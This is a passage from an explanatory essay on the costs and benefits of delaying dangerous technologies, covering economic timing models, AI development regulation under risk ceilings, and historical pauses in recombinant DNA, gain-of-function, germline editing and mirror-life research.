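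This applies the option value argument to morality, so the value of waiting again depends on the chance of learning something. MacAskill accepts that his conclusion holds only if moral philosophy can make at least some progress. Even if it can, that alone doesn't justify waiting a million years, because people might learn most of what they can in the first thousand.

The long reflection supports delaying advanced technology only indirectly. MacAskill expects the people doing the reflecting to have far more powerful technology and far greater intelligence than we have. They would postpone irreversible choices, such as settling other star systems. Building superintelligence first would be compatible with this if people could keep control of it and leave the large moral questions open. But MacAskill calls it reckless to hand the economy to obedient AI systems and tell them to work out what is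 right and then do it.

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, doubts that anyone could prevent irreversible change for so long. Within a few decades, many small choices add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take something close to a world government. People raised in a static society might come to think it ideal, and the reflection might never end if a small group could veto any proposal to end it. A narrower rule against settling other star systems would need much less control, but it would still have to bind everyone able to launch a ship.

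*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that the wait could also make people worse at thinking. False beliefs lead to failure in war, trade and engineering. Without those pressures, ideas might spread because they are flattering or because dissent is risky. According to the essay, this has already happened more in universities than in business. If the economy stopped growing, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and they would use moral arguments to compete for wealth. The essay concludes that reflection should go on alongside growth and space settlement instead of coming before them.

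By its own account, the essay criticizes a harsh version of the idea, since MacAskill does not clearly forbid economic growth. In *What We Owe the Future*, he wants many different societies and fairly free migration between them, so that people can show which ones they prefer by moving. But he also suggests that international rules might stop any country from becoming too populous. According to the essay, such rules could close the most attractive countries to migrants. Ord says that today's political debate falls far below the standard a long reflection would need, and he worries that some moral disagreements may never end. On the impersonal view, humanity would lose little by taking the time, but it is much less certain that it would use the time well.

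### What a year without science would cost

Most people care more about their grandchildren than about settlers in distant galaxies. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, a 2024 report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Matt Clancy estimates what nearer generations would lose if all science stopped for one year. The pause would delay gains in health and income. It would also postpone by a year what he calls the "time of perils", when small groups will be able to engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature. He assumes this period will begin in about 2038.

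He introduces the trade-off with a parent whose child will be born just as that time begins. Let *d* be the extra chance each year of dying from an engineered virus, and let *U* be the value of a whole life. One more year of danger reduces the expected value of the descendants' lives by 2*dU*, because the child's death would also prevent the grandchild's birth. The year of science would make the grandchild's life about 0.125% better through higher income and 0.261% better through longer life. The parent should therefore want the pause only if 2*d* exceeds 0.386%, or *d* is above roughly 0.2%.

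Clancy's full model adds realistic time lags. A discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology in the richest countries, and the technology takes another 54 to reach the average person in the world, whereas an engineered virus could cross borders in weeks. After those 74 years, the missing year of science leaves incomes about 0.25% lower than otherwise and sets health back by about seven months. In the version Clancy prefers, the break-even value of *d* is 0.1315%, which would mean more than ten million extra deaths a year, about as many as *The Economist* attributed to covid-19 in 2021.

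He estimates the real danger from a 2022 forecasting tournament in which up to 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, debated these risks with 14 biosecurity experts. He had to infer the yearly figures from their answers to broader questions.

| Source of the estimate | Extra yearly risk of death | Good done by $1 of science, compared with giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 |
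|---|---|---|
| No new danger | 0% | 69 times as much |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 68 times |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 48 times |
| Break-even | 0.1315% | No net benefit |

The break-even risk is about 63 times the superforecasters' estimate and more than three times the experts'. If engineered pandemics would kill many people but not destroy civilisation, both groups' forecasts imply that the pause would do more harm than good.

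The risk of extinction changes whether a pause is worthwhile. The experts' forecasts imply that the time of perils would carry a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 4,400, and the superforecasters' imply 1 in 625,000. Clancy measures the loss from extinction in years of total human wellbeing at today's level. The pause is worthwhile if the future beyond the present era is worth more than 95 such years on the experts' figures, or about 19,000 on the superforecasters'. Someone who expects a billion good years should therefore favour the pause on either estimate.

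Clancy trusts the superforecasters more. In the tournament, the people who best predicted what others would say also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Those most worried about AI were also much more worried about asteroids and volcanoes, which suggests a general pessimism. He also thinks a pause may come too late to matter, because scientists may already have published the dangerous knowledge. Faster science, he adds, might bring better defences. He estimates about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk, and recommends speeding up science and reducing its dangers as two separate projects.

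Even a 6% chance matters when the possible loss is this large. Suppose the experts' figures hold in those cases, and we count no safety benefit from faster science in the others. The pause is then worthwhile for anyone who values the later future at more than about 2,000 years of today's wellbeing. Clancy acknowledges that the bad cases could dominate the calculation, but he distrusts models so far from historical experience. His case against the pause therefore depends heavily on the hope that science will also produce defences.

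Holding back only the most dangerous biology would give up much less than stopping all science, and might prevent most of the danger. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Clancy quotes, doubted in 1955 that anyone could separate useful techniques from harmful ones for long. Clancy is less sceptical, and makes an exception to his general advice for work such as gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities.

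### Should later lives count for less?

Economists usually discount future benefits, for several reasons. Later generations will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them, and some expected benefits will never arrive because something goes wrong first. Ord accepts both reasons where they apply, but rejects a third, pure time preference, which counts wellbeing for less merely because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, one death today would matter as much as 145 deaths 500 years from now. Ord argues that people deserve equal treatment whenever they live, and cites evidence that most people care little about timing when the benefits go to others.

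Even a tiny discount rate overturns the result of "Astronomical Waste". If people discount all future wellbeing at a steady rate and the remaining risk is small, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 1% divided by that rate.

| Yearly discount rate | Delay worth one percentage point less risk |
|---|---|
| 0%, with a billion-year future | 10 million years |
| 0.01% | 100 years |
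| 0.1% | 10 years |
| 1% | 1 year |

A constant yearly risk of extinction has the same effect as a discount rate. The risk that accumulates during a delay can therefore shorten the best delay, even for someone who gives future welfare the same weight as present welfare.

Clancy discounts the future by 2% a year, his estimate of the yearly chance of an upheaval, most likely from AI, after which past trends would no longer be a guide. At that rate, there is a 22% chance that the old trends will still hold in 74 years, when the benefits of today's science reach the average person. Anyone who expects AI to transform the economy sooner would have reason to use a higher rate. That would strengthen the case for the pause, because the dangers in his model come decades before the benefits.

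He tests other discount rates for the value of the future after such an upheaval. If life went on much as it does now, with slowly rising incomes, the experts' estimate of extinction risk would justify the pause at any rate below about 1.4%, but the superforecasters' estimate would justify it only below about 0.05%. At 1.1%, the lowest long-run rate in the US government's 2023 guidance, whether the pause is justified depends on which forecasters one believes.

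### Doubts about the future and duties to the present

If the future is likely to contain more suffering than happiness, the impersonal view gives no reason to protect it. Bostrom's exchange rate stays the same if the future is merely less good than he hopes, because the losses from delay and extinction shrink in the same proportion. If AI systems replaced humanity but had good lives of their own, not all of the future's value would be lost from an impartial standpoint, although the people they replaced would still have lost everything.

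In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that humanity could survive and still have a future far worse than what is possible. This can strengthen the case for delay. If a delay made the whole future 1% better, for instance by giving people time to correct a moral error, that would be worth about as much as lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

People who care most about preventing suffering have less reason to rely on a long reflection. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, points out that if careful and compassionate people control the future, they will already have avoided most terrible outcomes. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return before such people take charge. On his view, a delay is useful only if somebody uses it to make those cases less likely.

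Another objection is that focusing on the future neglects people who are suffering now. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, traces longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, to a charitable movement that at first concentrated on poverty and factory farming. *Against Longtermism* criticizes a strong version of the view because it would have people ignore the effects of their actions over the next 100 to 1,000 years. Even on the lower estimate in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", the 620 million deaths during a ten-year delay are fewer than the lives lost by delaying settlement for a ten-thousandth of a second. A method that makes those deaths negligible could justify almost any sacrifice of people alive today.

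Ord says he does not want people to stop helping those in need today, and MacAskill hopes humanity will deal with poverty before the long reflection begins. These are reasonable replies about what to do first, but they don't cover a delay that itself keeps people poor. How serious the objection is depends on what people delay. In Clancy's model, a pause in basic research takes almost nothing from today's poor, because the average person would have waited 74 years for the results, but withholding a finished product such as the soil bacterium takes food from them this year.

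## Does waiting lower the total risk of catastrophe?

A long delay may make a step such as launching superintelligence safer. But it also prolongs exposure to state risks such as nuclear war, some of which the delayed technology might have removed. If that exposure adds as much danger as the delay removes, the total risk will be no lower, and people will have gone without food or medicine that the technology could have provided.

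In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues for delaying superintelligence only while a year of safety research removes more risk than the year adds. He guessed that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower this by about one percentage point. Natural risks add far less than that. He uses Ord's estimate that they total about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percentage points per year. But during a delay, humanity might also have to deal with human-made dangers, such as engineered viruses or molecular nanotechnology, without a superintelligence to help.

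### The best time to take a dangerous step

In 2021, Damon Binder turned this idea into a formula, in what Bostrom describes as a minimalist timing model. Let *k* be the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity before the launch. The starting danger *p*₀ and the rate of safety progress *r* are the same as in Bostrom's life-years formula. Binder assumes that a successful launch makes humanity safe for good, and asks only how to make that outcome as likely as possible. The chance that humanity survives for *t* years and then launches successfully is

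*W*(*t*) = exp(−*kt*) × [1 − *p*₀exp(−*rt*)].

Write *p* for the danger of launching after *t* years. If people wait another year, research lowers *p* by about *rp*. But humanity has a chance *k* of not surviving that year, which would waste a launch that had a probability 1 − *p* of succeeding. The gain equals the loss when *rp* = *k*(1 − *p*), so humanity should go ahead once the danger has fallen to

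*p*\* = *k*/(*k* + *r*), which takes *t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*k* + *r*)/*k*] years.

Suppose *k* is 0.001 per year and *r* is 0.05. The threshold is then about 2%. Humanity should wait about 46 years if the danger starts at 20%, and about 65 years if it starts at 50%. The table shows how the two kinds of danger change in the 50% case.

| Launch date | Chance of catastrophe during the wait | Chance that the launch is a catastrophe | Total risk |
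|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| In 20 years | 2.0% | 18.4% | 20% |
| In 50 years | 4.9% | 4.1% | 8.8% |
| In 65 years | 6.3% | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| In 100 years | 9.5% | 0.3% | 9.8% |
| In 200 years | 18.1% | Almost 0% | 18.1% |

Waiting 35 years too long raises the total risk by less than two percentage points, while launching 45 years too early raises it by twelve. On these figures, someone who is unsure of the best date should choose a later one.

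With the same starting risks and rate of safety progress, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal wait of zero for a 20% risk and 8.7 years for a 50% risk. The two formulas are almost identical, but they use different background hazards. Bostrom uses an individual's chance of dying, which is 2.5% a year in his example, while Binder uses humanity's chance of dying out, which is 25 times smaller here. If *k* is 0.025, Binder's formula also gives an optimal wait of zero for a 20% risk, and 8.1 years for a 50% risk. Someone who dies of old age during the wait cannot benefit from the launch, but humanity can still reach it. At today's death rate, about four billion people would die during a 65-year wait, and Binder's model gives those deaths no weight.

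The best wait also depends heavily on how dangerous the world is without the technology:

| Yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe | Danger at which to launch | Wait if the danger starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (natural causes only) | 0.002% | 184 years | 203 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 92 years | 110 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 46 years | 65 years |
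| 1 in 100 | 17% | 3.6 years | 22 years |

The bottom row may apply to a government even if it doesn't apply to humanity. A government that fears a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, and thinks superintelligence would protect it, has a reason to launch once the danger falls to 17%. Safety research that cut the danger from 30% to 15% might therefore persuade this government to launch immediately, even though humanity as a whole would be much safer if it waited.

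The model's weakest assumption is that the background danger never falls without the technology. If that danger, *k*, stays constant, something will eventually destroy humanity, so even a very risky launch is better than waiting forever. When safety research makes no progress, the formula favors launching immediately at a 90% risk. But if *k* started at 0.001 and fell by 1% a year, because of better treaties or medicine, the total background risk over all future time would be only about 9.5%. Never launching would then be safer than launching today at any higher risk.

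### Could faster progress be safer?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that technological progress itself could lower the background danger, and that slowing it would usually make humanity less safe.

Their simplest model assumes that each level of technology has its own hazard rate. A world that can engineer viruses but cannot yet detect them quickly is more dangerous than one that can do neither, and perhaps than one that can do both. With faster progress, humanity spends less time at each level. For example, a dangerous period that lasts a century at 0.2% a year carries a total risk of about 18%. If humanity passes through the same levels in fifty years, the risk is about 9.5%. If it stops halfway for good, catastrophe is eventually certain. Going back doesn't help for long either. A world returned to its state in 1924 would have to live through the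 nuclear standoffs again, and if it kept going back, one of them would presumably end in disaster.

This argument works only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero. If it doesn't, a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner infer that speed does no harm in that case, because they measure the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. But they acknowledge that faster growth can make the catastrophe happen sooner, which matters a great deal to the generations that would otherwise have lived before it.

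A second model gives a reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. In it, technology increases both wealth and danger, and a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Poor societies give up little, so the danger rises at first. It falls later because richer societies are willing to give up more, as in Jones's models. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the safe period closer, and the prospect of a richer future is also a reason to protect it more carefully now.

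In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if relative risk aversion is above 1. Safety spending must also be effective enough to lower the danger if people hold their consumption constant and spend all the gains from new technology on safety.

In an illustrative simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set relative risk aversion at 1.5 and today's hazard rate at 0.1% a year, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern. The hazard rate then rises for about 25 years before it falls, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving. If technology jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. But a one-off risk of just over 1% from the jump itself would cancel this small gain, so the simulation is a weak argument for hurrying a technology that might be far more dangerous than that.

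The result can reverse if safety depends on calendar time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, which falls as 1/(1 + *t*)² however fast technology advances. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the hazard rate falls quickly enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving forever. If technology grows faster, as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the hazard rate still falls, but so slowly that the total danger is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

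Many kinds of safety plausibly need calendar time. Richer societies can pay for more trials and more inspectors, but a trial of the soil bacterium over ten harvests still takes ten years. Rival governments may need decades to negotiate a treaty and learn to trust the inspections.

The second model also assumes a planner that responds to danger optimally, given how much it cares about the future, which real governments may not do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or overturn their result, though they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. *Summary: High risk, low reward* reports the objection that an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner alone, assumed that consumption drives the danger, whereas the most worrying dangers plausibly come from new technology. In the 2024 version, technology raises the danger directly, so the objection has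 less force.

Slowing down may not reduce step risks, which come from each new experiment. If an experiment is equally dangerous whenever it happens, doing experiments twice as fast doubles the yearly danger but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. If doubling the speed quadruples the yearly danger, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one experiment before the next, the total risk doubles. A permanent stop would avoid the risk from the remaining experiments.

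Good policy might limit this effect, because one safety measure can sometimes cover many experiments at once. Monitoring a city's wastewater for new diseases protects people from every biology laboratory there, but each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude only that the effect of speed on step risks is ambiguous.

In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, the safest rate of technological growth is "typically positive and may easily be high". A positive rate could still be slower than the present one, and the safest speed may have a limit because faster growth can increase step risks. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business leaders, quotes a passage that allows for this limit, but it goes too far by taking the paper to mean that people have to outrun danger and that slowing down doesn't reduce it. The paper is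 also about speeding up or slowing down technology as a whole, so it leaves open whether people should delay one exceptionally dangerous technology while the rest advances.

### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect people from them. *Differential technological development* explains that the aim is for technologies to arrive in a safer order. Defences against nanotechnology should be in place before many independent powers can use it to attack. Vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors should come early, and biological weapons as late as possible.

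Related ideas are much older. Sandberg begins *Differential Technology Development* with the Mohists of China's Warring States period, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical. A modern version is d/acc, a programme by Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The name stands partly for "defensive acceleration", and Big Think describes the programme as a response to people who treat faster technology as the overriding goal.

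The approach is attractive because, in Binder's formula, faster safety research raises *r* and protection against other threats lowers *k*. In the earlier example, a launch today would carry a 50% danger, *k* is 0.001 and *r* is 0.05.

| Change | Best wait | Total risk at the best date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 years | 8.1% |
| Safety research goes twice as fast | 39 years | 4.8% |
| Other dangers are half as great | 78 years | 4.8% |
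| Both | 46 years | 2.8% |

Doubling the speed of safety research and halving the other dangers together cut the total risk by about two thirds and shorten the wait by 19 years. The two improvements are equally useful, but halving the other dangers makes a longer wait best, while faster research makes a shorter one best. People who lose by waiting therefore have a particular reason to want more spending on safety research.

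A protective technology can also be a safer substitute for a dangerous one. A preprint on differential technology development cites the preference for low-emission technologies as a precedent. Similarly, the soil company could develop a version of its bacterium that cannot survive without a special nutrient. Farmers would still get their nitrogen, and the directors would have less reason to release the original.

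Differential development is compatible with the case for growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research. In an early version of *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Clancy adds that even a few years of differential development could be quite valuable if AI may soon transform the world.

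The hard part is getting people to develop technologies in the safer order. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, treats this as a problem of aligning a liberal society's institutions, and crucially its markets, with that order. Markets often reward the wrong technologies. A company can sell the bacterium to farmers, but it would struggle to sell a warning system that protects everyone's soil whether they pay or not. It may also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Research that explains how a virus evades a vaccine could help people design the next vaccine, but it could also help somebody design a worse virus.

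### A ceiling on danger and a deadline

Every calculation so far assumes a rate at which waiting makes the step safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan examines what a regulator can promise when nobody knows that rate. He models a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, research to make its AI more capable, and research to make it safer. The regulator wants to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling. It also wants no advance to arrive more than a year late, because a rival could overtake the company after that.

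The monthly danger in the model has two sources. State danger comes from having the current AI in use, and step danger comes from building a stronger one. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both:

monthly danger = (state danger + danger per step × speed) × exp(−*S*).

Slowing down without learning anything leaves the total step danger unchanged and prolongs the state danger. In one of Gan's simulations, a limit on capability research extends an 18-month development period to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, the delay raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

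Gan takes his main figures from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They cover the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. In Gan's version, three quarters of this risk falls in the last three months. He sets the ceiling on the risk at about 4.9% a month for three companies combined. Risk that stayed at that ceiling for 30 months would still add up to 77%.

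The plan Gan studies most closely is to learn first and develop later. For a year, the company uses all its computing power for safety research and doesn't improve its AI. It then follows its original development path one year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development takes an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and the company uses the rest for safety research.

This plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers receive nothing until the 30 months are over. Full service then resumes, so over five years they lose 13% of the value of the services they would otherwise have had. Gan doesn't count the value of surviving to use those services.

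| Plan | Productivity of safety research needed to keep the ceiling | Chance of catastrophe | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | None | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then give all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 8% | All | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then share it with customers | 1 | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |

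The figures for safety research productivity are relative to Gan's central assumption, which he sets at 1. The 12-month plan leaves an 8% risk if productivity is 0.69 and a 2% risk if it is 1. The full-speed figure of 75% also assumes a productivity of 1. A regulator who is confident that safety research works well can therefore choose between a much safer plan and a much cheaper one.

Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Gan infers his central value from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a system of strict safety approvals would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. He treats that system as a 12-month pause, which implies that one month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. That is roughly 20 times as fast as in the worked example of Binder's model, where research removes just under 5% a year. With Gan's rate, the best wait under Binder's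 formula would be six years instead of 65 when the danger starts at 50%. Different assumptions about this rate could explain much of the disagreement about long delays.

Low productivity can make the regulator's two promises incompatible. Without any safety knowledge, the state danger of the final AI would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. At the central productivity, this would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months the deadline allows, even if they used all the company's computing power. If productivity is below 0.57, no plan can keep both promises. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't establish whether any plan can.

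To get his figures, Gan also assumes that what researchers learn from today's AI will keep protecting people from much stronger systems. If half of that knowledge became useless as the AI improved, the 12-month plan would need a productivity above 1. The choice between Gan's plan and Bostrom's advice to build the system quickly and pause just before launch also depends on this assumption. If early knowledge lasts, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the start. If half of it becomes useless and stronger AI also makes safety research three times as productive, the best pause starts after about nine months. Waiting until then lowers the remaining risk only from 30% to 27%, and a catastrophe could happen before the pause begins.

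The model leaves out several practical problems by assuming that the company obeys the regulator, that outside assessors can measure the monthly danger, and that the danger ends when the final AI arrives. Gan also notes that computing power accumulated during a pause could make development more dangerous afterwards. Many experts put the risk at full speed far below 75%, but a lower figure doesn't change the productivity that the plans require, because Gan would lower the ceiling in proportion.

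If safety research is less productive than the regulator hoped, the regulator has to break either its ceiling on danger or its deadline. In one simulated rule that keeps to the ceiling, development falls 25 months behind when productivity is 0.5 and 52 months behind when it is 0.25, far more than the year a rival would need to catch up. Keeping to the deadline instead would mean allowing more danger than the regulator had promised. Gan therefore wants researchers to measure how much safety work reduces the danger and how well its results carry over to stronger AI, since good evidence on either would make it easier to keep both promises.

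## What happened when biologists paused dangerous research?

In Gan's model, researchers stop when a regulator tells them to. In practice, biologists and their governments have since 1974 halted work on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different species), on pathogens that scientists make more dangerous in the laboratory, and on children with edited genes. Since 2024, many biologists have also been trying to prevent mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, before anyone knows how to make it.

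### Recombinant DNA

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was the first to pause his research. In the early 1970s he was joining genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals, to other DNA. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, his colleague Robert Pollack worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and in the human gut. Berg had no plans to put them there, but he paused the work because he couldn't be certain that his staff were safe.

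Others moved faster, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had inserted a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Biologists feared that harmless microbes might acquire genes that let them resist drugs, make toxins or cause cancer. In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published an open letter in *Science* asking for a moratorium.

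The biologists asked for a narrow pause. According to Time's *Doomsday*, it covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists to wait until somebody had tried to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution of the outstanding questions". An international conference was to take up those questions, so the pause had a likely end point.

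Many scientists protested the pause, but according to the National Library of Medicine all of them complied. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists (Time counts 134) met at Asilomar in California, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the research under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this work in the United States, issued its guidelines in July 1976.

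The guidelines matched the precautions to the experiment. Physical containment ranged from P1, which was ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks and showers on the way out. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria. At its middle level, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture can hold a trillion bacteria, so ten thousand might still survive. The soil company would be using a similar form of containment if it bred a version of its bacterium that needed a special nutrient.

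Biologists learned little during those seven months about whether recombinant DNA was dangerous. They used the time to agree on precautions that assumed it was. Within a few years, experiments done under the guidelines suggested that the dangers were minimal. Most of what biologists learned about the risks came from this restricted research, although people remember Asilomar as a pause. The guidelines allowed for amendments, and the NIH relaxed them as experience accumulated. They are still in force after nearly fifty years, but in August 2026 the NIH (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and cuts paperwork for low-risk research.

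### Making pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research on pathogens has had a much messier history. Its defenders say it helps them predict how viruses will evolve and prepare vaccines, while critics fear that an enhanced pathogen could escape and start a pandemic.

In 2011, scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the halt lasted until January 2013. The US government published new rules for risky studies the next month, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

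In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. During the pause, officials commissioned a study of the risks and benefits and designed a system for a government panel to review the riskiest proposals before funding. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it adopted this system. Scientists still disagreed about whether the experiments were worth the danger.

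Privately funded laboratories and laboratories abroad were free to carry on. It is hard to say whether anyone else broke the pause, because people disagreed about what it covered. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) mentions concern over US-funded work in Wuhan, China, on bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes covid-19. Critics said that some of this work violated the pause, while the NIH said that it fell outside the definition.

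That concern helped produce a stricter US policy in 2024, which would have sent more experiments to special review. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, universities had already prepared for the policy when the White House issued an executive order on 5 May to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research".

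The 120 days passed without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that the White House had no practical reason to miss its deadline. The United States Government (2026) published its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* in July 2026, more than ten months late.

The policy bans federal funding for research that seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that only might produce such an outcome goes to a single independent review body, which should give its advice within 90 days. The policy covers all pathogens, whereas earlier rules relied on lists of them. Institutions that violate the policy can lose their federal money and access to new life-science funds for up to five years. Controlling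 privately funded work would require further legislation.

The policy holds that some research should not happen "in any circumstance". Other research is only delayed. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain suspended, about half of them connected with tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspension lasts until funding agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review system, so evidence that a tuberculosis project is safe cannot end it sooner. The policy gives the agencies 120 days to issue the guidance in one place and 180 in another, which means mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027.

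The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long argued for stricter rules, but he dislikes the policy's wording. He says in Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that it could turn out too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how agencies apply it. The American Society for Microbiology warns in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the ban will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, and one of its officers would rather see the government pay for safer laboratories. This objection is serious because the delayed research is supposed to protect people from the same kind of disaster that the delay is meant to prevent.

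### Editing genes that children inherit

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so that the resulting children can pass the change on. People worry that mistakes would harm children who had no say, and their descendants, and that parents would start choosing their children's traits, but nobody thinks the technology could end civilisation.

UN News (2015) reported in October that a UNESCO panel wanted a halt to such editing until the public had debated it more widely. That December, an international summit in Washington called clinical use irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate, but said laboratory research could continue.

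The stop lasted three years before the Chinese scientist He Jiankui openly broke it. At the second summit, in November 2018, he announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. According to a talk by the law professor Hank Greely, summarised in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), China then changed its law, and He served three years in jail and has since resumed gene-editing research without government support.

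In March 2019, CRISPR specialists from seven countries (CRISPR is the gene-editing tool that He had used) responded in *Nature* by calling for a global moratorium. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019), the proposal applied only to making genetically modified children. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports that the signatories wanted countries to agree not to approve this use "unless certain conditions are met", and that the NIH director backed them but stem cell scientists were divided.

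In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies went further and called for a 10-year moratorium on heritable genome editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). A statement from one of them, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, says that there is too little evidence that the practice is safe, that it has few medical uses now that other therapies are advancing quickly, and that there is no global agreement on the ethics (ISCT, 2025). The call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out. But Flinn (2025), in *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*, reports that the practice was already illegal in the United States, across Europe and in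 much of the rest of the world.

Scientists can gather some of the missing evidence during the pause by studying edited embryos without starting a pregnancy. In June 2026, ISCT drew attention to a report that base editing, which alters single letters of DNA, had fixed some mutations in human embryos but created others.

No experiment can produce agreement on the ethics, and nobody has the authority to declare that it exists. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, want the stop to last at least ten years and to continue until there are robust ethical and legal frameworks. The earliest it could end is therefore 2035, twenty years after the first summit. If supporters of the stop are right that hardly anyone needs the technique, few patients lose much by waiting. But some companies now want to offer it. In November 2025 the three organisations repeated their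 call in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), citing commercial efforts to make the practice seem normal.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that nobody should make one.

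Biologists fear that immune systems would largely fail to recognise mirror bacteria, because immune recognition depends on molecular shape. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not control them either. Some bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so a mirror version could probably feed outdoors. The biologists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Built-in safeguards would not be enough, since others could remove them once the organism existed.

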